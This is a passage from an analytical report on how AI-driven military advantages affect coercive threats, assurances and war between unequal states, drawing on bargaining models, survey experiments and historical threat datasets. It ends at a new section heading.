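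They are more hopeful about avoiding war when the weak side is unsure that the strong side will gain the lead. The example supports this only if the weak side is very doubtful. Suppose the strong side's chance of winning will either jump to 0.95 or stay at 0.6, and the strong side hands over the whole province for the first period. The weak side then does better to wait than attack only if it puts the chance of a jump below about one in five. Real rivals face higher costs of war than the example assumes, so they should be willing to wait even when they think a jump is more likely than that.

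Fearon shows that the strong side can also benefit from giving away some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. For the same reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating territory.

Bargaining can also fail when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. A demand that a weak side surrender its air defences or close its drone factories creates the same problem. The weak side may be able to do without the factories but still refuse, because closing them would expose it to later demands it could not accept.

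Powell describes the cost of staying armed as another motive for attack. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Cheap machines would reduce this cost for a government that can build them, but might increase it for a rival that has to keep buying defences against them.

Preventive motives rarely seem to have caused a war by themselves. In 1914, Germany's leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. But Fearon thinks this mainly made German leaders more willing to take risks, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

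### Striking first

Speed can also undo a settlement even when neither side is getting stronger. If attacking first brings a large advantage, each side needs a share that makes up for not attacking. Suppose the strong side would win with probability 0.95 if it struck first but only 0.7 if the weak side did, perhaps because a surprise attack could destroy many of its drones on the ground. With *a* at 0.02, the strong side needs at least 0.93 of the province to refrain from attacking. With *b* at 0.15, the weak side will give up no more than 0.85, so no division keeps both sides from attacking. If *a* had stayed at 0.15, the strong side would have needed only 0.80, and any share between 0.80 and 0.85 would have kept the peace.

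Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war on its own. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages make other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of agreements both sides would accept. Weapons that can disable an opponent's forces within minutes might be a harder case for his view than the armies of 1914, which took days to mobilize.

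### When a cheap threat is believable

In the models so far, the target could work out from known costs whether the strong side would fight. In a real crisis, the target has to guess whether the threat is a bluff. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) ask how that guess changes when the challenger has autonomous weapons and the target has none.

A challenger should carry out a threat of war when *pv* − *c* is above zero, where *p* is its probability of winning, *v* is the value it places on the stake and *c* is its cost of war. If the earlier costs are converted to fixed units, so that 0.15 becomes 15, a challenger with *p* at 0.6 and *c* at 15 should fight only for a stake worth more than 25. With *p* at 0.9 and *c* at 2, it should fight for anything worth more than about 2.2.

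The target cannot observe *v*, so a challenger that would never fight may threaten anyway. A costly signal deters such bluffs. A government can send one by sinking a cost, such as paying to mobilize troops whether or not a war follows, or by tying its hands, such as making a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. A tripwire force, a small unit that an attacker would have to kill on its way in, does some of both.

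The signal only has to deter bluffers, so a challenger can give up less to send it when it would lose less in a war. Suppose the target thinks the stake could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the challenger, with equal probability. A quarter of possible challengers would be bluffing with the older forces, but only about one in 45 with autonomous weapons. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that a weak target will take the threat seriously if the challenger just moves its autonomous weapons to the border.

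Quiet diplomacy, however, becomes less useful. A private demand is convincing partly because it risks provoking the other side to look for allies, buy weapons, strike first or walk away from a compromise. An overwhelmingly strong government has little to fear from any of these, so it can call every issue vital. Sterbenz and Trager link this to what the political scientist Todd Sechser calls "Goliath's curse".

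This is compatible with the claim that threats are believable when the challenger would lose little by carrying them out, because the two claims concern different doubts. The target may be sure that the challenger would fight over the province and still have no idea whether it would settle for half. When the challenger would lose little by fighting, most of the first doubt disappears, but the second becomes harder to resolve.

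Signals that require more sacrifice could help, but leaders look for the one that requires the least and still works. A government with drones at the border is unlikely to station soldiers there just to show that it cares. That leaves its reputation for carrying out threats, which it protects by carrying out the next one. Sterbenz and Trager warn that this makes war more likely, because the target also wants a reputation for firmness, and neither side can compromise without damaging its own.

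A government that expects to lose less in a war can also gain by threatening one over smaller issues. In the example, a government with the older forces would ignore any issue worth less than 25, but with the machines it can gain by threatening war over issues worth 3 or 4. Sterbenz and Trager suggest that this may partly explain American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere, but they call for research because the campaign against terrorism could also explain the strikes.

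Much less changes if the target can hurt the challenger at home. When *c* rises to 45, as it did with the missiles, only stakes above 50 justify a war. Half of the possible challengers would then be bluffing, and drones at the border would do little to show which ones. Sterbenz and Trager expect governments in this position to keep using signals that require sacrifice, including placing soldiers in danger. As machines take over more of the fighting, a willingness to risk lives should become a stronger sign of resolve.

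Their evidence that such weapons let a state fight with few losses comes mostly from remotely piloted aircraft. They report that no American pilot was a casualty in 568 drone strikes from 2002 to 2015. People flew those drones, so the figure shows how distance protects pilots, whether or not software makes the decisions. The targets also had little ability to strike the United States, and the argument should be strongest under that condition.

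### The argument that cheap threats fail

Three years before Sterbenz and Trager, Pfundstein Chamberlain argued nearly the opposite in *Cheap Threats* (2016). She asks why weak states so often defy the United States even though it usually carries out its threats. Her answer is that a volunteer army, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money let American leaders use force with little sacrifice. A president who cares only a little about an issue may therefore still threaten force, so the threat is not evidence to the target that he cares a lot.

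Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, reviews another scholar's evidence and is not convinced. She found that 55 percent of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards, but there were only 19 such threats, and a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

Sechser also disputes three of the successes. Historians have no proof that a supposed nuclear ultimatum to China in 1953 reached Beijing. In 1970 the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean mainly to deter the Soviet Union, while mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks. In 1972 the United States actually bombed North Vietnam, which then signed terms close to those it had accepted three months earlier. Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, almost the same as the post-Cold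 War rate.

One objection to the theory is that if war costs the United States so little, no one has much reason to doubt that it will fight. The political scientist Amy Zegart, who has also surveyed people on the question, argues that cheap, sustainable drone warfare makes threats more believable.

Pfundstein Chamberlain's case studies suggest that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected American strikes but thought the Americans would soon tire and leave. Sechser takes this as evidence that force was "not cheap enough". Bombing Libya in 2011 was cheap, but occupying it would have been expensive, and President Obama publicly ruled out ground troops. Gaddafi therefore had good reason to believe that the United States would bomb Libya but go no further.

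Sechser's argument is more convincing. The figures do not show that threats worked better when war was more costly, and the case studies fit his explanation at least as well as hers. But her cases reveal a weakness in Sterbenz and Trager's use of a single cost, *c*. A war can cost little to start and a lot to finish, and a target that can survive the opening stage has reason to wait. Drones and missiles mostly lower the cost of starting. Ground robots might lower the cost of finishing if they could hold a city, but taking one Russian position, as Ukraine's did in 2026, is far less than holding a city.

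### Domestic politics, misjudgement and speed

Fearon treats each government as a single person who suffers the losses from a war and enjoys the gains, but real leaders can gain from a war that hurts their country. Powell adds this possibility by splitting the strong side into a ruling faction and a rival faction. Suppose whoever holds power takes 80 percent of what the country has and leaves the rest to the other faction. The rulers have a 50 percent chance of staying in power if they settle and a 70 percent chance if they fight and win. If the country loses, both factions get nothing.

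If the rulers' country has a 60 percent chance of victory and war would destroy 30 percent of the prize, the rulers should accept any settlement that gives their country more than about 52 percent. The other side should concede up to 72 percent, so peace is possible. If the chance of victory rises to 90 percent and the destruction falls to 10 percent, the rulers would need slightly more than the entire prize to prefer peace, so even complete surrender would not satisfy them. A capability gap can therefore lead rulers to want a war that their country as a whole would do better to avoid.

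Soldiers' deaths are one restraint on such leaders. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that human losses keep voters from tolerating endless war, and that autonomous weapons remove this restraint. Wars fought with these weapons still cost money, though, and voters may object to the expense or to civilian deaths abroad.

The models also assume that leaders reason well from what they know. Fearon reports finding no clear case of leaders who lowered their estimate of victory during a crisis because the other side stood firm. Such cases should be common if his account of hidden military strength were complete. He suspects that analysts often reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is too complicated to predict. More data would not necessarily solve this problem, and officers could make it worse by trusting a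 ranking they have no time to check.

The models also cannot predict which disputes will end in war. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises can look alike in every way an observer can measure, yet only one turns violent. The percentages in the worked examples show the direction of a change's effect, but they are not forecasts.

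In every model here, one side has time to make an offer and the other has time to answer. AI-controlled systems might start fighting before either happens. Sterbenz and Trager compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another caused extreme swings in American share prices. They also see a possible benefit, since machines do not panic and may make fewer mistakes than frightened people. AI-assisted forces carry less of this risk as long as the people who approve each action have time to refuse.

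A weak side might choose to give up that time. In the example with the missiles, the strong side could demand everything because the weak side would lose by fighting. A machine that retaliates automatically would make the weak side's threat believable, because nobody could decide to yield instead. Rendall and colleagues think that automating even nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. But a government that does this may be unable to stop its machine from retaliating when it mistakes a radar fault for an attack.

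## Survey experiments on threats from a stronger side

The bargaining models include assumptions about what a target believes about a threat. Survey experiments measure such beliefs by randomly assigning people to read different versions of an imaginary crisis and comparing their answers. If the groups reading each version are large, a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the detail that changed.

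The beliefs that matter most here are *t* and *q*, the chances of suffering the threatened harm after defying and after complying.

### Power and the promise of restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that military power makes a challenger's threats more believable but also creates an assurance problem, because its promises of restraint become less believable. A stronger challenger is more likely to win a war, so it is more willing both to carry out its threat and to make another one after the target has given in. They do not think theory can settle which effect is larger.

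Sechser has argued that weak states defy strong ones to look tough and discourage further demands. Cebul and his co-authors offer a simpler explanation. If a target expects another demand whether or not it yields, it gains nothing by yielding, so it may as well keep what it has.

In March 2018 they tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to the US president in a scenario set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited chain that Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to harass American patrols to drive them out of nearby waters if Washington refused, and the Chinese president said he looked forward to peaceful relations if it agreed.

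Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region and would win a fight there, while others read that the United States did. Independently of this, some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, while others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for better terms. All respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it gave in. They also chose one of four responses, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died.

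Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.40 of a point and lowered belief in the promise by 0.18. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by 0.34 and left belief in the threat unchanged. If each point is worth about 20 percentage points, which is only a rough conversion, superiority raised *t* by about 8 percentage points and *q* by about 4, while a record of restraint lowered *q* by about 7.

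China's superiority lowered respondents' willingness to resist by 0.18 on the four-point scale and a good record lowered it by 0.29, although the two effects are too close to rank with confidence. On balance, then, power helped China get its way. But the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, which left room to make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that extra power could backfire against a target that already believes the threat, because it would then mainly make the promise less believable.

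The effect of power on trust is also small. Superiority alone accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how much people trusted China's promise. When Cebul and colleagues strictly correct for running several tests, the effect narrowly misses statistical significance in the simplest analysis but is significant in a fuller one.

The wording also makes the results harder to interpret. Respondents who read about Chinese superiority also read that China would win, so they may have given in because fighting looked hopeless, whatever they thought of the threat. Those who read about a bad record learned that Vietnam doubted China would "ever be satisfied with a compromise accord", which comes close to telling them the answer. No version described a China without a record, so the experiment cannot show whether a good record reassured respondents, a bad one alarmed them, or both.

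The team also separately analyzed 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree, as a rough stand-in for officials. In this group, a good record reduced resistance about 1.5 times as much as in the full sample, while the effect of superiority on resistance was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People who think further ahead may worry more about the next demand, or these results may just reflect the smaller sample.

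### Why targets expect punishment anyway

A target can distrust a promise of restraint even if the coercer means it. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, the political scientist Pauly (2024) calls the difficulty of threatening and reassuring at once the "assurance dilemma". The conclusion of his book on the subject, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. Only one involves bad faith, where a government has already decided to fight and makes its demand for show.

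More often, the coercer uses one punishment to back several demands. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders believed sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. An ally or a domestic rival with its own means of punishment may also ignore the deal. A concession may also reveal something that makes the coercer want more. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein tried to admit only what he thought his opponents already knew about Iraq's weapons programmes.

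The coercer can also lose control of the attack it threatens. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and had the raid prepared to make the threat more convincing. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the attack reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives.

Pauly finds the same problem in computer crime. In 2017 the WannaCry program locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 per computer to unlock them. Victims couldn't doubt the harm, which had already happened, but they had little reason to think that paying would undo it. A week later only about 300 had paid. Some of the others probably had backups, so distrust may not explain all the refusals.

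He recommends that coercers attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that they can lift the punishments one at a time. Coercers should also win over potential spoilers or shut them out, and tell the target what they already know about it, so that it can confess without revealing anything new. The United States and Britain did this last step with Libya in 2003, sharing intelligence they had gathered by penetrating a nuclear smuggling network before Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes. Eight years later they helped overthrow him, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

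Pauly's main cases are disputes over secret nuclear programmes, in which the target has an unusual amount to hide. The fear of revealing too much probably matters less when the demand is to leave a province. The fear that the coercer will carry on anyway applies to both kinds of dispute.

### Foreign officers on armed drones

Amy Zegart's *Cheap fights, credible threats* draws partly on a survey of 259 foreign military officers about what makes a threat believable. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she surveyed them between 2015 and 2017 while they were attending the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. She was interested in drones then under development, essentially fighter jets without pilots, rather than the Predators and Reapers already in use. She concludes that costly signals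 are less convincing than theorists assume, and that drones can show resolve in new ways.

Zegart claims three advantages for drones, beginning with endurance. Zegart had already argued in a 2014 essay, *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, that sending soldiers shows a willingness to start a war but not to sustain it, because voters tire of casualties. A government that loses nobody can say, "I can send drones at you, all day long, with no risk to me". This directly counters the expectation, reportedly held by Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, that the Americans will get bored and leave.

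She also thinks that the certainty of precise punishment can change an adversary's psychology. A commander who expects the next strike to find him personally may fear it more than heavier bombing that usually misses. The remaining advantage is relative cost, because a side with armed drones can do great harm at almost no cost to itself if the target has no armed drones. In 2014 a Reaper cost about $12 million, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter.

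Officers are better placed than the general public to judge a military threat. But most governments that send officers to American war colleges are on good terms with the United States, so few of these officers would have had reason to see themselves as targets. People may also find a threat believable and still not yield to it.

All three advantages make the harm larger or more likely if the target defies the threat. None gives the target a reason to expect the strikes to stop if it complies. Endurance may give it a reason to expect them to continue, because a government that can strike all day without risk can also keep striking after it gets what it asked for. Pauly quotes a description of drone warfare as an attempt to keep its targets in a "constant state of ambush", and he expects people in that position to lash out.

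### Threats that a machine would carry out

Zegart's argument works whether a person or a program flies the aircraft. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested what happens when a machine takes over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the most dangerous case. They start from Schelling's idea that a threat is more believable if the side making it can't back down, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws his steering wheel out of the window.

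In a September 2023 survey experiment, 800 British citizens read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Everyone first read a vague public warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft to help the Estonians. They then read a second version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. About half read that Putin would make the final decision. The rest read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected an attack by missiles or strike aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

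An explicit threat by itself raised the share of respondents who thought nuclear use likely from 35 to 56 percent and reduced support for the forbidden strikes from 54 to 45 percent. Automation added to this effect. People who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed the strikes, compared with 11 percent of the second group.

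A second experiment, on about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would have the last word. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in support for the strikes was no longer statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024, each of whom read all three versions. On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at almost the same level with the AI system (39.1 percent) as without it (38.5 percent). But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support the strikes when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven MPs.

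Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have trusted their estimates less because nobody can bargain with a computer, or they may have thought an AI system would give them a better excuse for backing down. The effect could also be due to chance, since the sample was small and the belief that should have driven the effect did not change.

Respondents also estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line, which is one part of *q*. In the first experiment, automation raised this estimate by about 13 points, slightly more than it raised *t*. If respondents had compared defiance with compliance as the earlier formula does, automation should have given them no more reason to comply.

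The MPs turned against the strikes anyway. Perhaps the AI system frightened them into caution without their comparing the risks closely. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if backing down got the system switched off, but nothing in the scenario indicated that it would. The MPs' average estimates also suggest they had little to gain from complying. They put the chance of an accidental launch at 28 percent with the AI system and 26 percent without it, and by their estimates respecting Putin's line lowered the danger by only 11 or 12 points in either case.

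Schwartz and Horowitz warn that their results do not suggest that states should automate nuclear launches, because doing so could make nuclear war more likely. They want governments to prepare for rivals who might be tempted to automate. Their data also give a would-be coercer reasons for caution. Explicit nuclear threats made the public more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation had only a small and uneven advantage among the people closest to power.

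The respondents also knew for certain that the system was on. A real target would have to rely on the coercer's word or its own spies, and the coercer could secretly keep a way to switch the system off. If the target suspects this, the system may add very little leverage while still creating a risk of accidental war.

### Respondents and leaders

Leaders and ordinary citizens often react to a scenario in the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 experiments run on both the public and elites. The effects on the two groups had the same direction in over 98 percent of the experiments and were of similar size in almost 90 percent. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, and the MPs were more sceptical of Putin's threat than the public was. Public opinion can also influence leaders. In another experiment they cite, Israeli parliamentarians were more willing to use force when they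 learned that the public favoured it.

A bigger difference is that respondents risk nothing and are told who would win or whether a weapon was switched on, while a government at war has to guess. Leaders under attack may have lost relatives or colleagues, and some expect to die or go to prison if they surrender. Real fear might make them yield sooner than a respondent would, while anger or the threat of a coup might make them hold out longer. So the experiments are reasonable evidence that superiority affects trust as well as fear, but the effects could be much larger or smaller in a war.

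The people in the two experiments were also poor stand-ins for a weak target. Americans and Britons live in nuclear-armed countries, and the scenarios asked them about islands and a country that were not their own. By contrast, Cebul and colleagues recount that in early 2003 the United States refused to promise Saddam Hussein that he could stay in power if he gave up the weapons it accused him of having. For a leader in that position, *q* includes his own overthrow and probably counts for far more than it did for an American thinking about the Senkakus.

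### Whether better machines make the problem worse

None of these studies compared human-operated, AI-assisted and AI-controlled conventional forces, so applying their findings to such forces requires inference. The earlier example, with a stake worth 10 and a threatened harm of 20, shows roughly how much trust a coercer can lose before its threat stops working. With *t* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, complying was better by 11.

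Suppose new machines raise *t* to 0.95 and cut the target's chance of keeping the stake from 0.5 to 0.4. If *q* stays at 0.1, the advantage of complying grows to 13. If *q* rises above 0.2, the target is less inclined to comply than it was before the machines, but it would do better by fighting only if *q* passed 0.75. A moderate loss of trust therefore makes coercion harder without defeating it, and a target should refuse on these grounds alone only if it is nearly sure of being attacked anyway.

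Better machines could raise *q* in several ways. A side that fights with cheap drones has much less reason to stop once it gets what it wanted than one that loses soldiers every day. Cheap weapons may also increase the number of spoilers, such as militias or impatient allies that keep attacking after the main parties have settled. If the machines are AI-controlled, the coercer may not be able to stop them in time. Russia's V2U drones without radios, for example, could not receive a recall order after launch. An AI-assisted force should be easier to stop, because people can withhold approval for attacks as soon as the other side gives in.

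Some features of the same machines could lower *q*. A drone that keeps its radio link can turn back in seconds, which would have saved Rotterdam. Precise weapons can spare units that stop fighting while hitting those that continue, so soldiers can see that compliance protects them. Good surveillance could also ease the fear of confessing, because a coercer that has watched a site for months has less to learn from an admission. But the coercer would have to show the target some of what it knew, which intelligence services dislike doing.

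A capability gap probably makes the assurance problem worse, mainly because the stronger side has less reason of its own to stop. How much worse depends on whether that side can call off its machines and whether the target can see that it has done so.

### Making restraint believable

Keeping a deal is the only remedy these experiments support, and a rival can see whether the stronger side does so. But this is little help to a government that needs trust in the middle of a crisis. Dividing the demands, as Pauly recommends, can produce some evidence sooner. If a small concession does end one punishment, the target has a reason to risk a larger concession.

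Patell and Guest look for stronger guarantees for their scenario, in which the United States has a very large lead in AI. They reject spending money to prove good intentions. An aggressive government would pay as readily as a restrained one, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals quiet until its lead is secure. A useful measure has to make breaking the promise expensive or impossible, and rivals have to be able to tell that it does.

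A public pledge is the easiest measure to observe. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that assurances can be credible when an audience might punish a leader for breaking them. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country benefited. Rivals can confirm that the president made the pledge, but they have to wait to see whether he keeps it.

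A law requiring Congress to approve a first strike would be harder to discard, and anyone could read it. It would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by machines alone might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Secret operations are another gap, since the president can sometimes delay telling Congress about them, and a foreign government can hardly verify that nothing is happening if Congress does not know.

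Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI system should behave. Rivals could read the document but would struggle to confirm that the system followed it. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a copy of the model can cheaply undo much of its safety training. Rivals would also need to know that no second, secret system existed, which might require them to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Chips that enforce limits in hardware might help, but their designers think they could take several years to develop.

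Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or only within set limits. A rival could verify a physical limit more easily than a software one, because an engineer can estimate an interceptor's range from its size and fuel, while an update can change a limit set in software.

Short range also suits what Pauly considers the ideal threat, one that stops being dangerous when the target complies. Troops who withdraw beyond the reach of short-range drones are safer even if the coercer's promises are worthless, at least until the coercer moves the drones forward. This works for a demand to leave a place but not for a demand to disarm, because disarming leaves the target more exposed than before.

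One of the strangest proposals, and the one that looks easiest to inspect, is for the United States to house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Inspectors could count the chips abroad, but they would also need to know how many remained at home to judge how much the loss would hurt. The host would have to act before American forces recovered the chips, and a government expecting to dominate the world might accept the loss. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

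## The historical record of threats and wars between unequal sides

Governments that defied real threats have lost territory, armies and sometimes power. Scholars have collected enough of these cases to count how often the stronger side prevailed, though nearly all involved human-operated forces.

### Threats since 1918

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state told another to change something or face military force. Sechser built a new dataset because the two in common use were not designed for studying threats and include border skirmishes, airspace violations and surprise attacks that came with no demand.

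A threat qualified only if one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force, in words or by conspicuously moving troops. Sechser left out threats made during a war because he thought they probably worked differently from peacetime threats. He also left out demands to accept something the challenger had already seized, since the target could comply by doing nothing. He kept likely bluffs and pretexts for war because the target might not have recognised them at the time.

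The targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded in 36 percent of episodes (59 of 163), while those that spent less succeeded in 60 percent (28 of 47). Nuclear-armed challengers did worst against opponents without nuclear weapons, succeeding in 6 of 33 episodes. The challenger plausibly hinted at using nuclear weapons in only one of those six, the Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956.

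Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* puts the success rate of strong states at about a third. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), a collection of American case studies, also found more failures than successes. Its findings are not independent of Sechser's, since he used the book to help find his cases.

Sechser's percentages count a threat as successful only if the target complied in full, so a challenger whose threat failed may still have got some or all of what it demanded. A state that demanded a whole province and got half of it counts as having failed. So does the American-led coalition that told Iraq to leave Kuwait in 1990 and then drove it out by force.

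The difference between 36 and 60 percent is also less certain than it looks, because some of the 210 episodes come from the same dispute. Japan made a long series of threats against China in the 1930s, and Britain and France made several against Germany over reparations. Episodes from the same dispute tend to turn out alike, so these 210 provide less information than 210 separate disputes would.

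### Goliath's curse

Even so, stronger challengers do worse than weaker ones in the raw figures, when presumably they should do better. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains this by reputation. A weak state that gives in shows that it can be pushed, which invites another demand. A weak state may therefore fight a war it expects to lose in order to make the next demand smaller.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models two successive disputes in which the strong side does not know whether its opponent is "tough", meaning that a war would harm the opponent relatively little, or "weak". In the model, only tough opponents refuse the first demand, so the strong side takes a refusal as evidence of toughness and asks for less in the second dispute. A weak opponent may therefore gain by refusing too.

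Suppose the strong side would win a war with probability 0.8, and a war would do the weak side damage equal to 0.25 of the province's value to it. If this is the only dispute, fighting is worth 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 to the weak side, so it should hand over the province.

Suppose both sides expect a second dispute, over something worth 0.8 as much in today's terms. If the weak side gives in, the strong side will demand everything again and leave it with nothing. If the weak side fights and the strong side concludes that war costs the weak side only 0.05, the next demand will be at most 0.85. That leaves the weak side 0.15, worth 0.12 today. Fighting is then worth −0.05 + 0.12 = 0.07, compared with 0 for giving in.

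The strong side could avoid this war by demanding only 93 percent of the province, since the remaining 7 percent would compensate the weak side for the damage to its reputation. A payment worth as much as that 7 percent would also work. In Sechser's account, though, military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much their targets care about reputation, and so to offer too little.

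His main illustration is Stalin's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base, anchorage rights and a new border near Leningrad. At one point Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and kept asking whether Finland might give up this or that island. The Finns realised this was a test of their resolve and refused to play along. Stalin believed the Finns would not dare to fight and moved little from his original demands. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more than Stalin had first asked for.

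By that measure the Finns did badly. But *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (Sechser, 2022), which compares the Winter War with the invasion of Ukraine, notes that Stalin also aimed to install a puppet government in Finland. He failed there, but in 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939. Four countries are too few to prove that defiance is the better choice, but the Finns' fear of further demands was reasonable.

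The evidence that strong states' threats often fail is stronger than the evidence that reputation is the reason. Finland's refusal also fits the simpler explanation that giving up the islands would have made a later attack easier. The low success rates of richer and nuclear-armed challengers are consistent with Sechser's theory, as he says, but several other theories predict the same rates.

### Demands that are too large, and other explanations

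Sechser's review of Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* lists some explanations for why powerful states often fail to coerce weaker ones. Allen and Fordham argue that powerful states ask for too much. Haun argues similarly that the United States has often demanded a change of regime or valuable parts of a country's homeland. De Wijk blames overconfidence in military superiority and a poor understanding of how determined the opponent is. Byman and Waxman point to America's aversion to killing civilians, which lets an opponent hamper air strikes by putting civilians in the way.

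If strong states' threats often fail because they demand too much, the low success rate may not mean that strength is useless. Suppose a strong state demands 90 percent of what is in dispute and gets it one time in three, while a weaker state demands 20 percent and gets it six times in ten. On average, the strong state gains 30 percent of what is in dispute from its threats and the weaker state gains 12 percent, even before counting anything the strong state takes by force after a refusal.

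Sechser also concludes from his model that a threat is more likely to succeed against a target the challenger believes is determined, because the challenger then demands less. The record may therefore include successes that were small demands on stubborn countries and failures that were bold demands on countries that looked easy to frighten.

The dataset gives some support to the idea that threats need a costly signal behind them. Half of the threats accompanied by a mobilization or other show of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest. However, governments that mobilized their troops probably cared more about the dispute to begin with, and may have been more careful about what they asked for, so the show of force itself may have caused little of their success.

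Another problem is assuring the weaker side that it will be safe if it complies. Monteiro (2010) argues in *Why U.S. Power Does Not Deter Challenges* that Soviet leaders could feel safe complying with an American demand because they were able to retaliate, an ability that Serbia and Iraq lacked.

Success rates cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict that strong states will often fail. Sechser recorded what each demand was about but not how large it was, and his published comparisons examine one factor at a time. The right explanation matters to a government with a new lead in AI-controlled forces. If its threats fail because its demands are too large or ignore the target's concern for its reputation, it can ask for less, but if they fail because the target doubts its promises, the target may refuse a smaller demand too.

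### Concessions that came before any threat

A more basic problem is that a dataset of threats leaves out disputes that were settled without one. A government that knows it would lose a war will often give way early, perhaps by dropping a claim or signing a trade agreement it dislikes. Governments that hold out until the other side threatens force are more likely than others to have a special reason to resist. Political scientists call this a selection effect.

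The record could be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. In 100 disputes, the challenger is much stronger, and 60 targets concede without being threatened. The challenger threatens the other 40 and 14 comply, a success rate of 35 percent. In another 100 disputes, the challenger is weaker, and only 5 targets concede without being threatened. The challenger risks threatening just 20 of the rest, which it has noticed are distracted or hardly care. Twelve of those comply, a success rate of 60 percent.

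The strong challengers got their way peacefully in 74 disputes out of 100, and the weak ones in 17. A scholar who counted only the threats would miss this difference, find almost exactly the pattern in Sechser's data, and might conclude that strength is a handicap.

This does not show that the real figures look like that, because quiet concessions leave few traces and nobody knows how many there were. Sechser tried to include threats that produced immediate compliance, which older datasets tend to miss. But newspapers of the time documented more than 90 percent of his cases, so successful private threats are probably underrepresented.

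Governments' choice of targets is some evidence that they believe strength helps. Minor powers were the targets in 85 percent of challenger-target pairs. Leaders could be wrong that strength helps, but it would be strange for them to keep targeting weaker countries for eighty years if doing so made success less likely.

Counts of deterrence have a related flaw, because when an attack doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the threat prevented it or nobody was planning one. Two other scholars whom Sechser cites found that threats made to protect another country worked in 59 and 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for compellence. Sechser treats the comparison as tentative.

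The record suggests that once a dispute reaches an open threat, superior strength alone does not make the target likely to give in. Strength may have achieved a great deal before that point, but how much remains an open question.

### Wars between unequal sides

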